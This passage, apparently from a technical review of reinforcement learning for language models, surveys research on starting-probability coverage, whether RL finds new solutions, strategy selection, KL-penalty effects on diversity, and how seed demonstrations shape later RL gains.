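Clay and colleagues, whose experiment on a single competition problem appeared earlier, ran a similar test with an exact film quotation as the target. They took unmodified models and copies fine-tuned on the quotation, and measured how often each model produced it before and after RL with a right-or-wrong reward.

| Model | Unmodified: before → after RL | Fine-tuned on the quotation: before → after RL |
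|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% |

In the unmodified column, the starting probability varies along with the model's size and family, so the column alone doesn't show where a threshold lies. Each row gives a cleaner comparison, between a model and its fine-tuned copy. In the last three rows, the copy succeeded where the original failed or barely improved. Qwen2-7B started at 3.5% and made no visible progress for about 40 updates before it converged, which is the kind of slow start the growth law describes.

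Partial credit made rare behaviour easier to find here too. Clay and colleagues replaced the right-or-wrong reward with one based on how many letters of the model's output would have to change to match the quotation. Qwen3-1.7B went from producing the exact text about 0.5% of the time to almost half the time. But the new reward also gave credit for near misses, and the fine-tuned copy did worse with it than with the stricter reward. In the competition problem, the copy that they had trained away from the answer never recovered it, but with partial credit its average reward still rose to about 0.6, because it was relearning intermediate steps that would have earned nothing under a right-or-wrong reward.

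### Coverage

Theorists call the probability that a starting model gives to good responses its *coverage*. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a coefficient:

C = the largest value, over prompts and responses, of (probability under the best policy) / (probability under the starting model)

If the best policy gives a response half the time and the starting model gives it once in 10,000 attempts, C is at least 5,000. The best policy here is the one that maximises reward minus a KL penalty. Foster and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of responses an algorithm must sample is at least of the order of

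min(C, exp(R/β))

where R is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty. The second term appears because the penalty limits how far the best policy can move from the start. At a typical β of 0.04 and a maximum reward of 1, exp(R/β) is about 72 billion, so in practice C is usually the smaller term.

The bound limits how few samples an algorithm can draw from the model, however cleverly it explores, but not how little feedback it can use. Foster and colleagues point to an exploration method whose need for reward evaluations doesn't depend on coverage, although nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Good exploration can therefore save expensive feedback, such as human judgements, but finding a rare response still takes many samples. The proofs concern a simplified model in which only a linear layer learns.

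*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) finds the same dependence on rarity for a form of policy gradient. The number of updates grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is the starting probability of the correct response. The paper also shows why partial credit helps so much. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right one time in ten, so a complete solution appears once in ten billion attempts. If the reward confirms each step separately, the model needs about ten tries per step, or about 100 in total.

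A low starting probability does less harm if each round of training multiplies the odds of a good response. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) study this in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* using *parity*, the product of a list of numbers that are each +1 or −1. Predicting the product of 50 such numbers in one step is extremely hard for a neural network, but multiplying them one at a time is easy. In their training text, a share p of the demonstrations were long and showed every intermediate product, while the rest were short and gave only the answer.

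Transformers trained on this text learned to write long, correct answers with probability p. Otherwise they guessed, and were right half the time. Now suppose that a round of RL keeps only the correct responses and trains the model to imitate them. All of the long responses survive but only half of the short ones, so the new share of long responses is

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p / (1 + p)

The odds of a long response, p/(1 − p), double every round. Once p passes one third, a model that always picks the most likely next token will write out the whole calculation. This takes six rounds if p starts at 1%, and 19 if it starts at one in a million.

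The doubling depends on finding enough long responses in each round, which takes more samples when they are rare. Tsilivis and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear model, that the total number of samples stays manageable unless the share of long demonstrations is exponentially small in the length of the list. In their transformer experiments with 25% long demonstrations, ordinary next-token training left accuracy at chance after about ten million examples, but RL raised it to 100% within a handful of updates. They also fine-tuned a Llama model on school mathematics with only 5% of the examples including any reasoning. RL quickly raised its accuracy to that of a model fine-tuned on full reasoning throughout.

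*The Coverage Principle* (2025) shows that next-token training can improve coverage faster than it reduces average prediction error, the usual measure of progress in pretraining. Two models with similar prediction errors can therefore be quite different starting points for RL.

### Does RL find anything new?

If RL can only reinforce responses that the model already samples, perhaps it never teaches a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the originals overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about nine percentage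 points more of the problems than its RL version when both had 128 attempts.

A base model might reach correct answers by lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its rare successes. For 24 out of 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it solved, the base model produced at least one solution with valid reasoning. In one RL run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. In contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning improved performance at every number of attempts. They concluded that current RL makes a model's existing solutions more reliable but can narrow the range of problems it solves.

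Liu and colleagues replied in *ProRL* (2025) that RL can reach new solutions if training lasts long enough. They used a KL penalty, periodically reset its reference model, and took other measures to keep the model exploring. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares four authors with *ProRL*, then tested the ProRL models with thousands of attempts per question. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model did solve. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, the first version raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both it and the starting model solved every puzzle when given 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the first version still had an advantage at the largest number of attempts tested.

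Studies in other domains found more evidence that RL lets a model solve new problems. *AuXSpec* (2026) compared models that write formal specifications for programs, giving each up to 256 attempts. The RL model solved 33 problems that the SFT model it started from did not, and the SFT model solved only one that the RL model missed. The RL model's lead shrank from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the SFT model would probably have solved some of the 33 with more attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found a smaller gain for models that search for information. On questions that required a comparison, the model could solve five new ones after RL and could no longer solve one.

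Researchers disagree partly about what counts as new. No response has a probability of exactly zero, so a response can only be new within some number of attempts, and researchers who choose different numbers will reach different conclusions. For a developer, a solution that appears once in a million attempts is effectively absent. These comparisons also start from models whose training data nobody controlled. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) objects that the evidence for the sceptical view is observational, because nobody had supplied the missing content and tested whether RL then learned it.

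In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) controlled everything the model saw by training a transformer from scratch on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them. One rule might turn "ae" into "c" and another "bc" into "a", so a model can reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". RL rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the right letter, but on harder problems, applying one rule at a time exceeded the permitted length. The model had to combine several rules in a single step, such as going straight from "bae" to "a", and the training text never contained such steps.

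On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the model solved problems at both levels within 16 attempts. By checking every step against the rules, Abdulsalam and colleagues found that RL first made the single-rule steps more reliable. Combined steps became common only after about 5,000 updates and overtook single-rule steps at around 12,500. Most of the training problems could be solved without combined steps, so the model had successes to learn from long before it could solve the hard ones.

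The model developed combined steps only if its pretraining text had shown reductions in unbroken chains. When the researchers broke up the chains but kept the same overall share of reductions, the model never reliably developed the combined steps. They got similar results with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. After RL, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four difficulty levels within 16 attempts, while its starting version rarely solved any within 1,024. The trained model also applied a simplification that neither the demonstrations nor the training problems had called for, correctly in seven of nine cases. RL can therefore produce a complete strategy that the starting model almost never samples, if the model can already carry out the parts and partial versions earn rewards.

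*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows that a model can have the skills a task needs and still fail to combine them. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Each model could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 test problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem. Qu then gave some copies 100 or 300 worked examples of combinations before RL. The table gives single-attempt accuracy before and after the same RL.

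| Model | No examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

RL did not help the two Qwen models without examples of combinations, but 100 examples were enough for it to work. Qu also gave combination examples to copies that had learned only the first operation. With 100 examples, these copies still solved no problems after RL. With 300, they solved between 0.1% and 0.5% of problems before RL and between 17% and 40% after it.

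Gemma improved without any examples, despite initially scoring zero on the test problems, because RL could start from a few successes on the training problems. Qu found that before training began, Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 problems used in RL at least once in 64 attempts.

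## When several strategies work, which one does RL settle on?

A model that succeeds often enough for RL to work usually succeeds in more than one way. Under the growth law, a strategy benefits from being common as well as from being accurate, so a common but mediocre strategy can compete with a rarer, better one. RL usually settles on the more accurate strategy, but not always, and accuracy before RL doesn't always predict the exceptions.

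### Three formats, one survivor

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models, so they knew every solution format the models had seen. They used general mathematical text and up to three sets of worked problems. The solutions in TinyGSM are Python functions, those in OpenMathInstruct1 contain code between special tags, and those in OpenMathInstruct2 are ordinary prose. An answer's format therefore shows which set it imitates.

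The researchers then ran RL on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. Most runs used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older algorithm than GRPO that estimates advantages with a second network. A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets switched to writing only functions during its first pass through the problems, and its accuracy rose fastest during this switch. By the end of RL, the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers had risen by about five percentage points, but pass@64 had fallen slightly.

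The narrowing extended to details that don't affect the reward. A model trained only on functions before RL settled on one type of quotation mark for the comment restating the question. Variety can also disappear quickly in larger models. *All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) trained two vision-language models, with three and seven billion parameters, and the diversity of their reasoning dropped sharply within 20 steps of GRPO.

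Zhao and colleagues found that the surviving format was usually the most accurate one before RL, but not always:

| Model size | Worked problems in pretraining | Most accurate format before RL | Format after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three sets | Functions | Functions |
| 150 million | Functions, and tagged code four times | Functions | Functions |
| 150 million | Functions, and tagged code eight times | Functions | Tagged code |
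| 1 billion | All three sets | Functions | Prose |

### Four passes or eight

The second and third models in the table differ only in how many passes they made over the tagged-code set. The four-pass model began RL with tagged code in 62% of its answers and functions in 28%. Functions were more accurate, and the model switched to them within the first pass through the RL problems. The eight-pass model started with similar shares, and functions were again more accurate, but it ended up writing almost only tagged code. It finished with lower accuracy than the four-pass model, and its accuracy fell further near the end of training. Each mixture led to the same format again under GRPO, so chance variation in a single run is an unlikely explanation.

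The measured shares and accuracies can't explain this difference. If the other 10% of answers always fail, the growth law predicts that functions gain on tagged code from the start when they are at least 1.09 times as accurate, for example 33% against 30%. With a smaller lead, functions lose ground at first but recover as the failing answers disappear. As long as the accuracies stay fixed, the law doesn't predict that the less accurate format will take over almost completely.

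Zhao and colleagues may have measured accuracy on the wrong problems. They used GSM8K's test problems, whereas the rewards came from its training problems. The tagged-code set contains solutions to those training problems, while TinyGSM consists of new problems modelled on them. After eight passes, the model may have memorised enough tagged solutions to earn more reward with tagged code during RL, even though functions worked better on unfamiliar problems. Memorisation would also fit the poor test results. A developer could check this by measuring each format's accuracy on the training problems before RL. Reflection AI's forecasts avoid the mismatch because they use prevalence and selective advantage measured on the rollouts that RL scores.

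The billion-parameter model is harder to explain. Before RL, prose was its rarest format and less accurate than functions, but prose became the dominant format during training, and the model finished with higher accuracy than the smaller one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to reason correctly in prose, while a smaller one depends on simple, predictable code. If so, a format's potential for improvement would matter as well as its starting accuracy. But a format that starts out both rarer and less accurate should become rarer still before it has time to improve. Memorisation may have helped here too, since the prose set also draws on GSM8K's training problems and larger models tend to memorise more.

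Model size also changed the outcome for the four-pass mixture, where the larger model settled on tagged code and the smaller one on functions. A training recipe tested on a small model may therefore lead to a different strategy in the full-sized model.

### Selecting a strategy and improving it

A model trained with RL can also keep several strategies and use each where it works best. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) gave a model arithmetic problems in which numbers wrap around after 10 and have unfamiliar names. In evaluation problems, the model applies a list of operations to a known number. In inversion problems, it is given the result and must find the starting number.

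The model could reason forward, following the operations in order, or backward, undoing them from the end. Forward reasoning suits evaluation and backward reasoning suits inversion. Either method can solve both types of problem, but the unsuitable one requires building and solving an equation. Krishnamurthy and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on forward examples, backward examples or an even mixture, using problems with two to five operations. They then ran GRPO on problems of either the same length or greater length. The table shows accuracy on problems with six to nine operations.

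| Reasoning in the SFT examples | After SFT | After RL on 2–5 operations | After RL on 6–9 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

After RL on the longer problems, the mixed model reasoned forward on evaluation problems and backward on inversion problems, and solved at least 94% of each type. The single-method models didn't learn the other method during RL, and still solved only about 11% of the problems suited to it.

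A policy has a separate distribution over responses for each prompt, so RL can settle on a different strategy for each type of problem that the model can recognise. When evaluation problems made up 90% of the RL data, forward reasoning rose to about 90% of answers, but the model kept backward reasoning for the remaining problems and was right almost every time. Someone who looked only at the total use of each method could wrongly conclude that RL was eliminating backward reasoning. The problems in Zhao and colleagues' experiments were all school arithmetic, so there may have been no recognisable group on which a second format worked better.

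Krishnamurthy and colleagues distinguish *strategy selection*, choosing a suitable method, from *strategy improvement*, carrying it out more accurately. Selection took about 40 updates, and accuracy kept rising long afterwards. RL on the shorter problems produced only selection. It raised the mixed model's accuracy because the model chose the right method more often, but it slightly harmed the single-method models, which had nothing to choose between. RL on longer problems also taught the models to carry out their methods more accurately. The backward-only model's accuracy on inversion problems rose from 39% to 96%.

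Selection may be fast because it needs only a few small changes. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that RL changes a model's choices at relatively few tokens, mostly where the model is uncertain which line of reasoning to follow. A solution written as a function differs from a prose solution from the first words, so changing the probability of those words can change the whole answer. The paper also introduces a method that adjusts the model at these decision points without RL. It matches or beats full RL on reasoning after a few minutes of training on one GPU with tens of problems.

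Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, measured selection more directly. They sorted a model's solutions into patterns, such as checking each step or checking only at the end. They measured each pattern's success rate by giving the model the opening of a solution that used the pattern and letting the model finish. RL shifted the model towards patterns with higher success rates, while the success rate of each pattern often stayed about the same, especially on a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. They also fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of patterns before RL. All the copies ended up settling on the best pattern, though some got there quickly and others struggled for a while first.

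Their theory of selection assumes that each pattern's success rate stays fixed. This is reasonable for the number puzzle, but not for backward reasoning in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments, where the success rate more than doubled. If one strategy has more room to improve than another, the best strategy at the start of RL may not be the best at the end.

The mixed model also had unusually favourable conditions. Both methods started with equal shares, so prevalence didn't favour the worse one. The gaps in accuracy were wide. On the longer evaluation problems, the forward-only model scored 97% before RL and the backward-only model 12%. Even so, the result depended on the learning rate. At five times the usual rate, the mixed model finished with an average reward of 51–54% in three of four settings, compared with 96–98% at the usual rate. The low scores are close to those of the single-method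 models, so in these runs the model may have settled on one method for every problem before it learned to tell the two types apart. In the fourth setting, with a stronger KL penalty and small groups, the mixed model still reached 96%.

RL also settled on the more accurate strategy in the parity experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues, where long answers were always right and short ones were right only half the time. But RL helped only if the model had already learned to do the long calculation. When RL began too early in training, answers grew longer but did not always become accurate. In another test, on multiplying seven-digit numbers, only 10% of the training examples showed the working. None of the three runs learned the long method from these examples, so RL had no accurate strategy to reinforce.

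### Right and wrong favourites

The best strategy may be one the model almost never uses. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* using chess puzzles, which have only one right move at each step, so a computer can check the answer. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then ran GRPO on puzzles. The reward was 1 if the model got every move right and 0 otherwise.

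For a model with 50 million parameters, they estimated the probability of every legal move in a set of test positions, averaging over 128 samples of the model's reasoning. On easy puzzles, RL mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's three most probable. On hard puzzles, it more often brought correct moves from below 5% into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move in the top three while the correct move stayed outside. In one hard puzzle, the correct move rose from near the bottom of the ranking to first over 750 updates, although a wrong move kept much of the probability.

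A wrong move never earns a reward, and these test positions were not in the training set. The wrong moves that the model favoured presumably became more probable because they resembled moves that had worked in other puzzles. The growth law leaves out this kind of generalisation.

Shen and colleagues found that sharpening a model's existing preferences, which is sometimes said to be all RL does, accounted for only 17% of the difference between the model before and after RL. They simulated sharpening by raising all of the model's original move probabilities to the single power that fit best and rescaling them, which makes likely moves likelier and unlikely ones rarer. RL both discovered right moves and strengthened wrong ones, which also helps explain why it improved accuracy with one attempt but barely changed pass@16 in most of their models.

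The entropy of the model's move choices, a measure of how spread out they are, fell from 1.37 to 0.71, while the entropy of its reasoning tokens fell only from 0.54 to 0.49. A developer who monitors only token entropy could therefore miss a large loss of variety in the model's decisions.

### What a KL penalty preserves

The KL penalty is an obvious way to protect variety, because it discourages the policy from moving away from its starting distribution. Zhao and colleagues raised its coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 for the small model trained on all three formats. The model still answered mostly with functions but continued to give some answers in prose. Its single-attempt accuracy was about the same as before, and its pass@64 no longer fell. Removing the penalty gave much the same result as a coefficient of 0.001.

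Chen and colleagues show that the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also applies to whole strategies, as long as their success rates stay fixed. The optimum multiplies each strategy's starting share by exp(success rate/β), then rescales the results so they sum to one. If functions are one percentage point more accurate than prose, the optimum multiplies the odds of functions over prose by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, at β = 0.001, but by only 2.7 at β = 0.01. With a five-point lead, the multiplier at β = 0.01 is about 148. A penalty of this size therefore protects a worse strategy only when the accuracy gap is small. As β approaches zero, the most accurate strategy's share of the optimum approaches one, whatever the starting shares. If a run with a very weak penalty ends on a worse strategy, the cause must be how training moved towards the optimum, or success rates that changed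 along the way.

The same coefficient can have different effects in different algorithms. Zhao and colleagues found that a coefficient of 0.01 no longer preserved the prose answers with GRPO. They suggest this is because their PPO code subtracted the penalty from the reward, while their GRPO code added it to the training loss.

At the optimum, equally successful strategies keep the proportions they started with, however uneven. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective therefore reduces diversity by design, whichever algorithm optimises it. *Reverse KL*, the usual form, averages over the new policy's responses, while *forward KL* averages over the starting model's. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to the field's reliance on reverse KL and recommends looking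 at other measures of distance. But GX-Chen and colleagues found that neither forward nor reverse KL preserves diversity by itself. They instead rescale the rewards so that the optimum gives substantial probability to every group of high-scoring responses.

Sinha and colleagues also divide the reward for each outcome by the policy's current probability of producing it, so rare successes count for more. The best policy then produces outcomes in proportion to their original rewards. The KL penalty is no longer needed to prevent collapse, so developers can use it to keep the model close to its starting behaviour if they want to.

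Another way to limit narrowing is to restart each round of training from the original model. Zhao and colleagues tried this with expert iteration, in which the current model generates answers and the researchers fine-tune the original model on the correct ones. Over several rounds, the small models shifted only mildly towards one format, but they ended with lower accuracy than under PPO.

None of these methods can preserve variety that the model lost before RL. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared versions of the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 from each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, averaging over 15 tasks. The table shows how each stage changed this variety, as a percentage of the base model's level.

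| Version | SFT | Preference tuning | RL | Variety remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, trained to reason at length | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, trained to answer directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL directly from the base model | none | none | −7 | 93% |

SFT and preference tuning removed far more variety than RL did. The Think model learned from about 2.3 million examples written by only two other models, which probably explains why it lost so much variety early on. The same RL method then slightly increased variety in Think and reduced it in Instruct, so the effect of RL depended on the starting model.

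These averages overstate the loss of useful strategies, because wrong answers also count towards variety. On GSM8K, the models that went straight to RL got 49–61% of single attempts right, compared with 93% for Think, so some of their extra variety came from mistakes. The loss also varied widely between tasks. On GSM8K, RL reduced Instruct's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the reward concentrating answers on the dominant correct strategy.

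## What can a small set of demonstrations change before RL starts?

If a model rarely shows a behaviour, a developer can use seed demonstrations to teach it, as Qu did with 100 worked examples of combined operations. But each demonstration contains a way of reasoning, an answer format, a particular length and usually a correct solution, and any of these might be what helps RL later.

### Two models and one number game

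Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, ran the same RL on two base models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 PPO updates, Qwen solved about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%.

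Qwen's accuracy began to climb around update 30, when its responses also became much longer. Another language model counted four behaviours in the responses: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning a failed approach), subgoal setting (breaking the problem into steps) and backward chaining (reasoning from the target back to the given numbers). Before RL, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did. Even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked.

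This comparison can't establish that the behaviours caused Qwen's success, because the two models differ in their pretraining data and much else. Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed the behaviours and kept the model the same.

### What the controls rule out

The demonstrations came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was asked to solve 1,200 Countdown games in each of five styles. One style used all four behaviours, one used only backtracking, and the other three combined backtracking with one other behaviour. Each style provided 1,000 examples for training and 200 for evaluation, and the models made five passes over the training examples. RL then generated about 256,000 attempts, so the demonstrations were a tiny part of what the models learned from.

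Two further sets served as controls and contained no reasoning. In another version of the all-behaviours set, every answer was wrong.

| Demonstrations given to Llama | Accuracy after RL | Explanation tested |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 30% | |
| Empty reasoning | About 30–35% | Learning the response format is enough |
| Placeholder tokens, as long as real reasoning | About 30–35% | Longer responses are enough |
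| All four behaviours | Similar to Qwen or better | |
| All four behaviours, wrong answers only | Same as with correct answers | Llama needs correct solutions to copy |

The way of reasoning in the demonstrations is the remaining explanation for Llama's improvement, since the format, the extra length and Claude's answers don't account for it. However, all five behaviour sets included backtracking, so the experiment doesn't show whether another behaviour, such as verification, would have been enough without it.

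Demonstrations can also remove a useful habit. After training on the empty reasoning, Qwen stopped exploring the behaviours that had helped it before.

In models primed with all four behaviours, backtracking and verification became more common during RL, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. But when the demonstrations combined one of these declining behaviours with backtracking alone, it persisted throughout RL. This may be because RL can only select against a behaviour if some responses lack it. If nearly every response contains both backtracking and subgoals, there are few responses without subgoals to reinforce, and the factor π(1 − π) in the growth law is close to zero for both behaviours. A model that has learned four behaviours probably mixes them differently from one response to the next, so RL can reinforce some mixes over others. Whether a behaviour survives may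 therefore depend on the make-up of the seed set, even if the behaviour's usefulness stays the same.

All of these demonstrations came from Countdown itself, so Gandhi and colleagues also tried more general text. They searched 200,000 documents from collections of mathematical web text and found that backtracking and verification were rare. From one of the collections, they built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one with many examples of the four behaviours and one with very few. Another model rewrote all the documents in the same question, reasoning and answer format. After the same RL on Countdown, the Llama trained on the first set did about as well as Qwen, while the Llama trained on the second improved little. Llama had therefore learned the behaviours from mathematical text and applied them to Countdown.

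### Which errors are harmless

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, also found that wrong answers in the demonstrations do little damage. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on reasoning that a stronger model, QwQ-32B, had written for Countdown problems. One copy learned from correct solutions, one from wrong solutions and one from responses with no readable answer. All three reached similar rewards during RL.

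Cai and colleagues tested a different kind of error by shuffling the solutions in their best demonstrations for three types of puzzle, so that each problem came with the solution to another. After RL, the models trained on these demonstrations solved 0% of the puzzles of each type.

A wrong solution still uses the numbers in the question, so the model can learn from it how to search for an answer, whereas a shuffled solution teaches the model to disregard the question. Cai and colleagues think the model learned the false pairings too firmly for PPO to undo. But PPO's failure doesn't prove that the habit of disregarding the question would resist correction, because RL has nothing to reinforce when the model never succeeds. On two of the puzzles, copies trained on fewer than about 5,000 shuffled examples began to earn a little reward after 60 to 80 updates.

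Flawless demonstrations can also prepare a model poorly for RL. *Tailored Primitive Initialization is the Secret Key to Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on school arithmetic and "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which the solver works out who always lies and who always tells the truth. A program can write perfect solutions to both kinds of problem. Models fine-tuned on the program's solutions gained less from RL than models fine-tuned on a language model's solutions, even though about 5% of the language model's puzzle solutions were wrong. On arithmetic, the models trained on the program's solutions had scored fairly high before RL. Yao and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to a lack of variety, since the program's solutions cover only a few ways of reasoning.

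Sometimes the format alone helps. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), a model fine-tuned on eight correctly formatted examples with corrupted content reached 69.3% after RL, better than RL without demonstrations. Gandhi and colleagues' empty demonstrations also taught a format, but Llama gained almost nothing from them. The reward in that study included a small bonus for correct formatting, so Llama could have learned the format during RL without the demonstrations. Format demonstrations are probably most useful when a model would otherwise lose rewards because the checker can't parse its answers.

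### How much backtracking to demonstrate

Cai and colleagues directly varied the amount of backtracking. They had a search program solve puzzles and write out its steps, then inserted a chosen number of wrong turns, each followed by a return to the right path. The puzzles were Countdown, Sudoku and Arc 1D. In Arc 1D, the model has to work out a rule that transforms one row of cells into another.

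| Puzzle | Before training | Best number of backtracks | After RL with that number | After RL with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 1.8% | 0 | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Countdown | 0.4% | 1 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| Sudoku | 0% | 5 | 28.9% | 14.4% |

The conclusion that harder problems need more backtracking is plausible, since a solver is more likely to take a wrong turn in a large search space, but it rests on only three puzzles. In Sudoku, demonstrations with one or ten backtracks made training break down, while demonstrations with none still led to 14.4%. Some of the differences may therefore reflect unstable training rather than the amount of backtracking.

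The experiment shows that the best demonstrations depend on the task. Backtracking was essential to Llama's progress in Countdown but hindered it in Arc 1D, where accuracy fell as the number of backtracks rose.

Cai and colleagues also tested short demonstrations with hardly any backtracking. For each of eight tasks, they trained a model by RL, collected its solutions to new problems, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on them. After its own RL, the fresh copy did better than the first model on six of the eight tasks. Cai and colleagues present this as evidence against Gandhi and colleagues, but the two exceptions were Sudoku and Countdown, and the two studies' results agree on Countdown, the only game they share. The comparison also favours the fresh copy, because it benefits from both its own RL and the RL that produced its demonstrations.

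Demonstrations can also teach too shallow a version of a useful behaviour. *ASTER* (2026) compared ways of preparing a four-billion-parameter model to use tools while reasoning. Two existing sets of demonstrations contained only a few short tool calls per problem. Models first trained on either set learned to use tools mainly for quick checks, and after RL they did no better than a model that had seen no demonstrations.

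### Variety matters more than frequency

A behaviour doesn't have to be common in the demonstrations. In *Behavior Injection*, Cen, Yao and colleagues (2025) added three behaviours to ordinary worked solutions to arithmetic word problems, keeping the number of demonstrations at 2,000. Computing intermediate results separately appeared in every step. They inserted the other two with a probability of 10% each. One was gathering the relevant facts before a calculation, and the other was trying to work out a quantity too early, noticing the problem and going back.

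The method was also tested with 5,000 demonstrations on PromptBench, a set of more abstract reasoning problems. The table shows accuracy before and after the same RL training.

| Model and problems | Ordinary demonstrations | With added behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, word problems | 40.2% → 46.2% | 44.8% → 91.4% |
| Qwen-3B, word problems | 38.0% → 57.2% | 59.2% → 89.6% |
| Llama-1B, word problems | 29.6% → 31.0% | 40.4% → 64.6% |
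| Qwen-1.5B, PromptBench | 13.6% → 37.8% | 2.2% → 55.2% |
| Llama-1B, PromptBench | 12.6% → 27.8% | 6.0% → 47.6% |

More data did not have the same effect. Qwen-1.5B reached only 60.4% after RL when it was first trained on 8,000 demonstrations, produced by shuffling the facts within the word problems. When Cen and colleagues changed how often they inserted the two occasional behaviours, the results hardly differed, as long as the behaviours appeared at all. Once the model has learned a behaviour, RL can apparently adjust how often the model uses it by itself. This presumably applies to unwanted behaviours too, and the researchers warn that someone could misuse the method.

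To explain the gains, they estimate how much an update on one problem improves the model on others. For GRPO, the improvement is proportional to

√(α(1 − α)) × a measure of how updates on one problem affect others

where α is the share of rollouts in the group that are correct. The first factor is the standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards, which Reflection AI also used to forecast gains. It is largest when half of the attempts succeed. On the word problems, the added behaviours increased the share of problems with mixed outcomes. They also increased the second factor, so that what the model learned from one problem helped more with the rest.

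Yao and colleagues tested the effect of variety more directly. They had a small model attempt some problems, asked a stronger model to analyse the mistakes, and turned the analysis into instructions for different ways of reasoning. The stronger model then wrote demonstrations that followed these instructions. Llama-1B did better after RL when 8,000 demonstrations covered 25 ways of reasoning than when the same number covered four.

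This approach usually beat demonstrations based on Gandhi and colleagues' four behaviours. The exception was Qwen-0.5B on arithmetic, perhaps because such a small model can't learn many strategies at once. Raising the temperature of the model that wrote the demonstrations, which makes its word choices more random, is a less reliable way to add variety. It generally improved the results up to a point, but at a temperature of 1.6 the demonstrations became so poor that the trained models scored close to zero even after RL.

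### When more imitation makes RL less effective

Developers often choose SFT data by how well the model scores before RL, assuming that a better score after SFT leads to a better model after RL. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) challenges this assumption. The PromptBench results are a clear counterexample, because the models with the added behaviours scored well below the others before RL but well above them afterwards. RL also included problems easier than those in the test, which probably gave these models their first successes.

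Reflection AI saw a similar result with Beam when its researchers rewrote the reasoning in their conversation demonstrations to make it shorter and less formulaic. Beam's score before RL didn't change, but it then rose much faster under an identical RL recipe. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* likewise found no statistically significant correlation between accuracy before and after RL, though this doesn't rule out a weak relationship.

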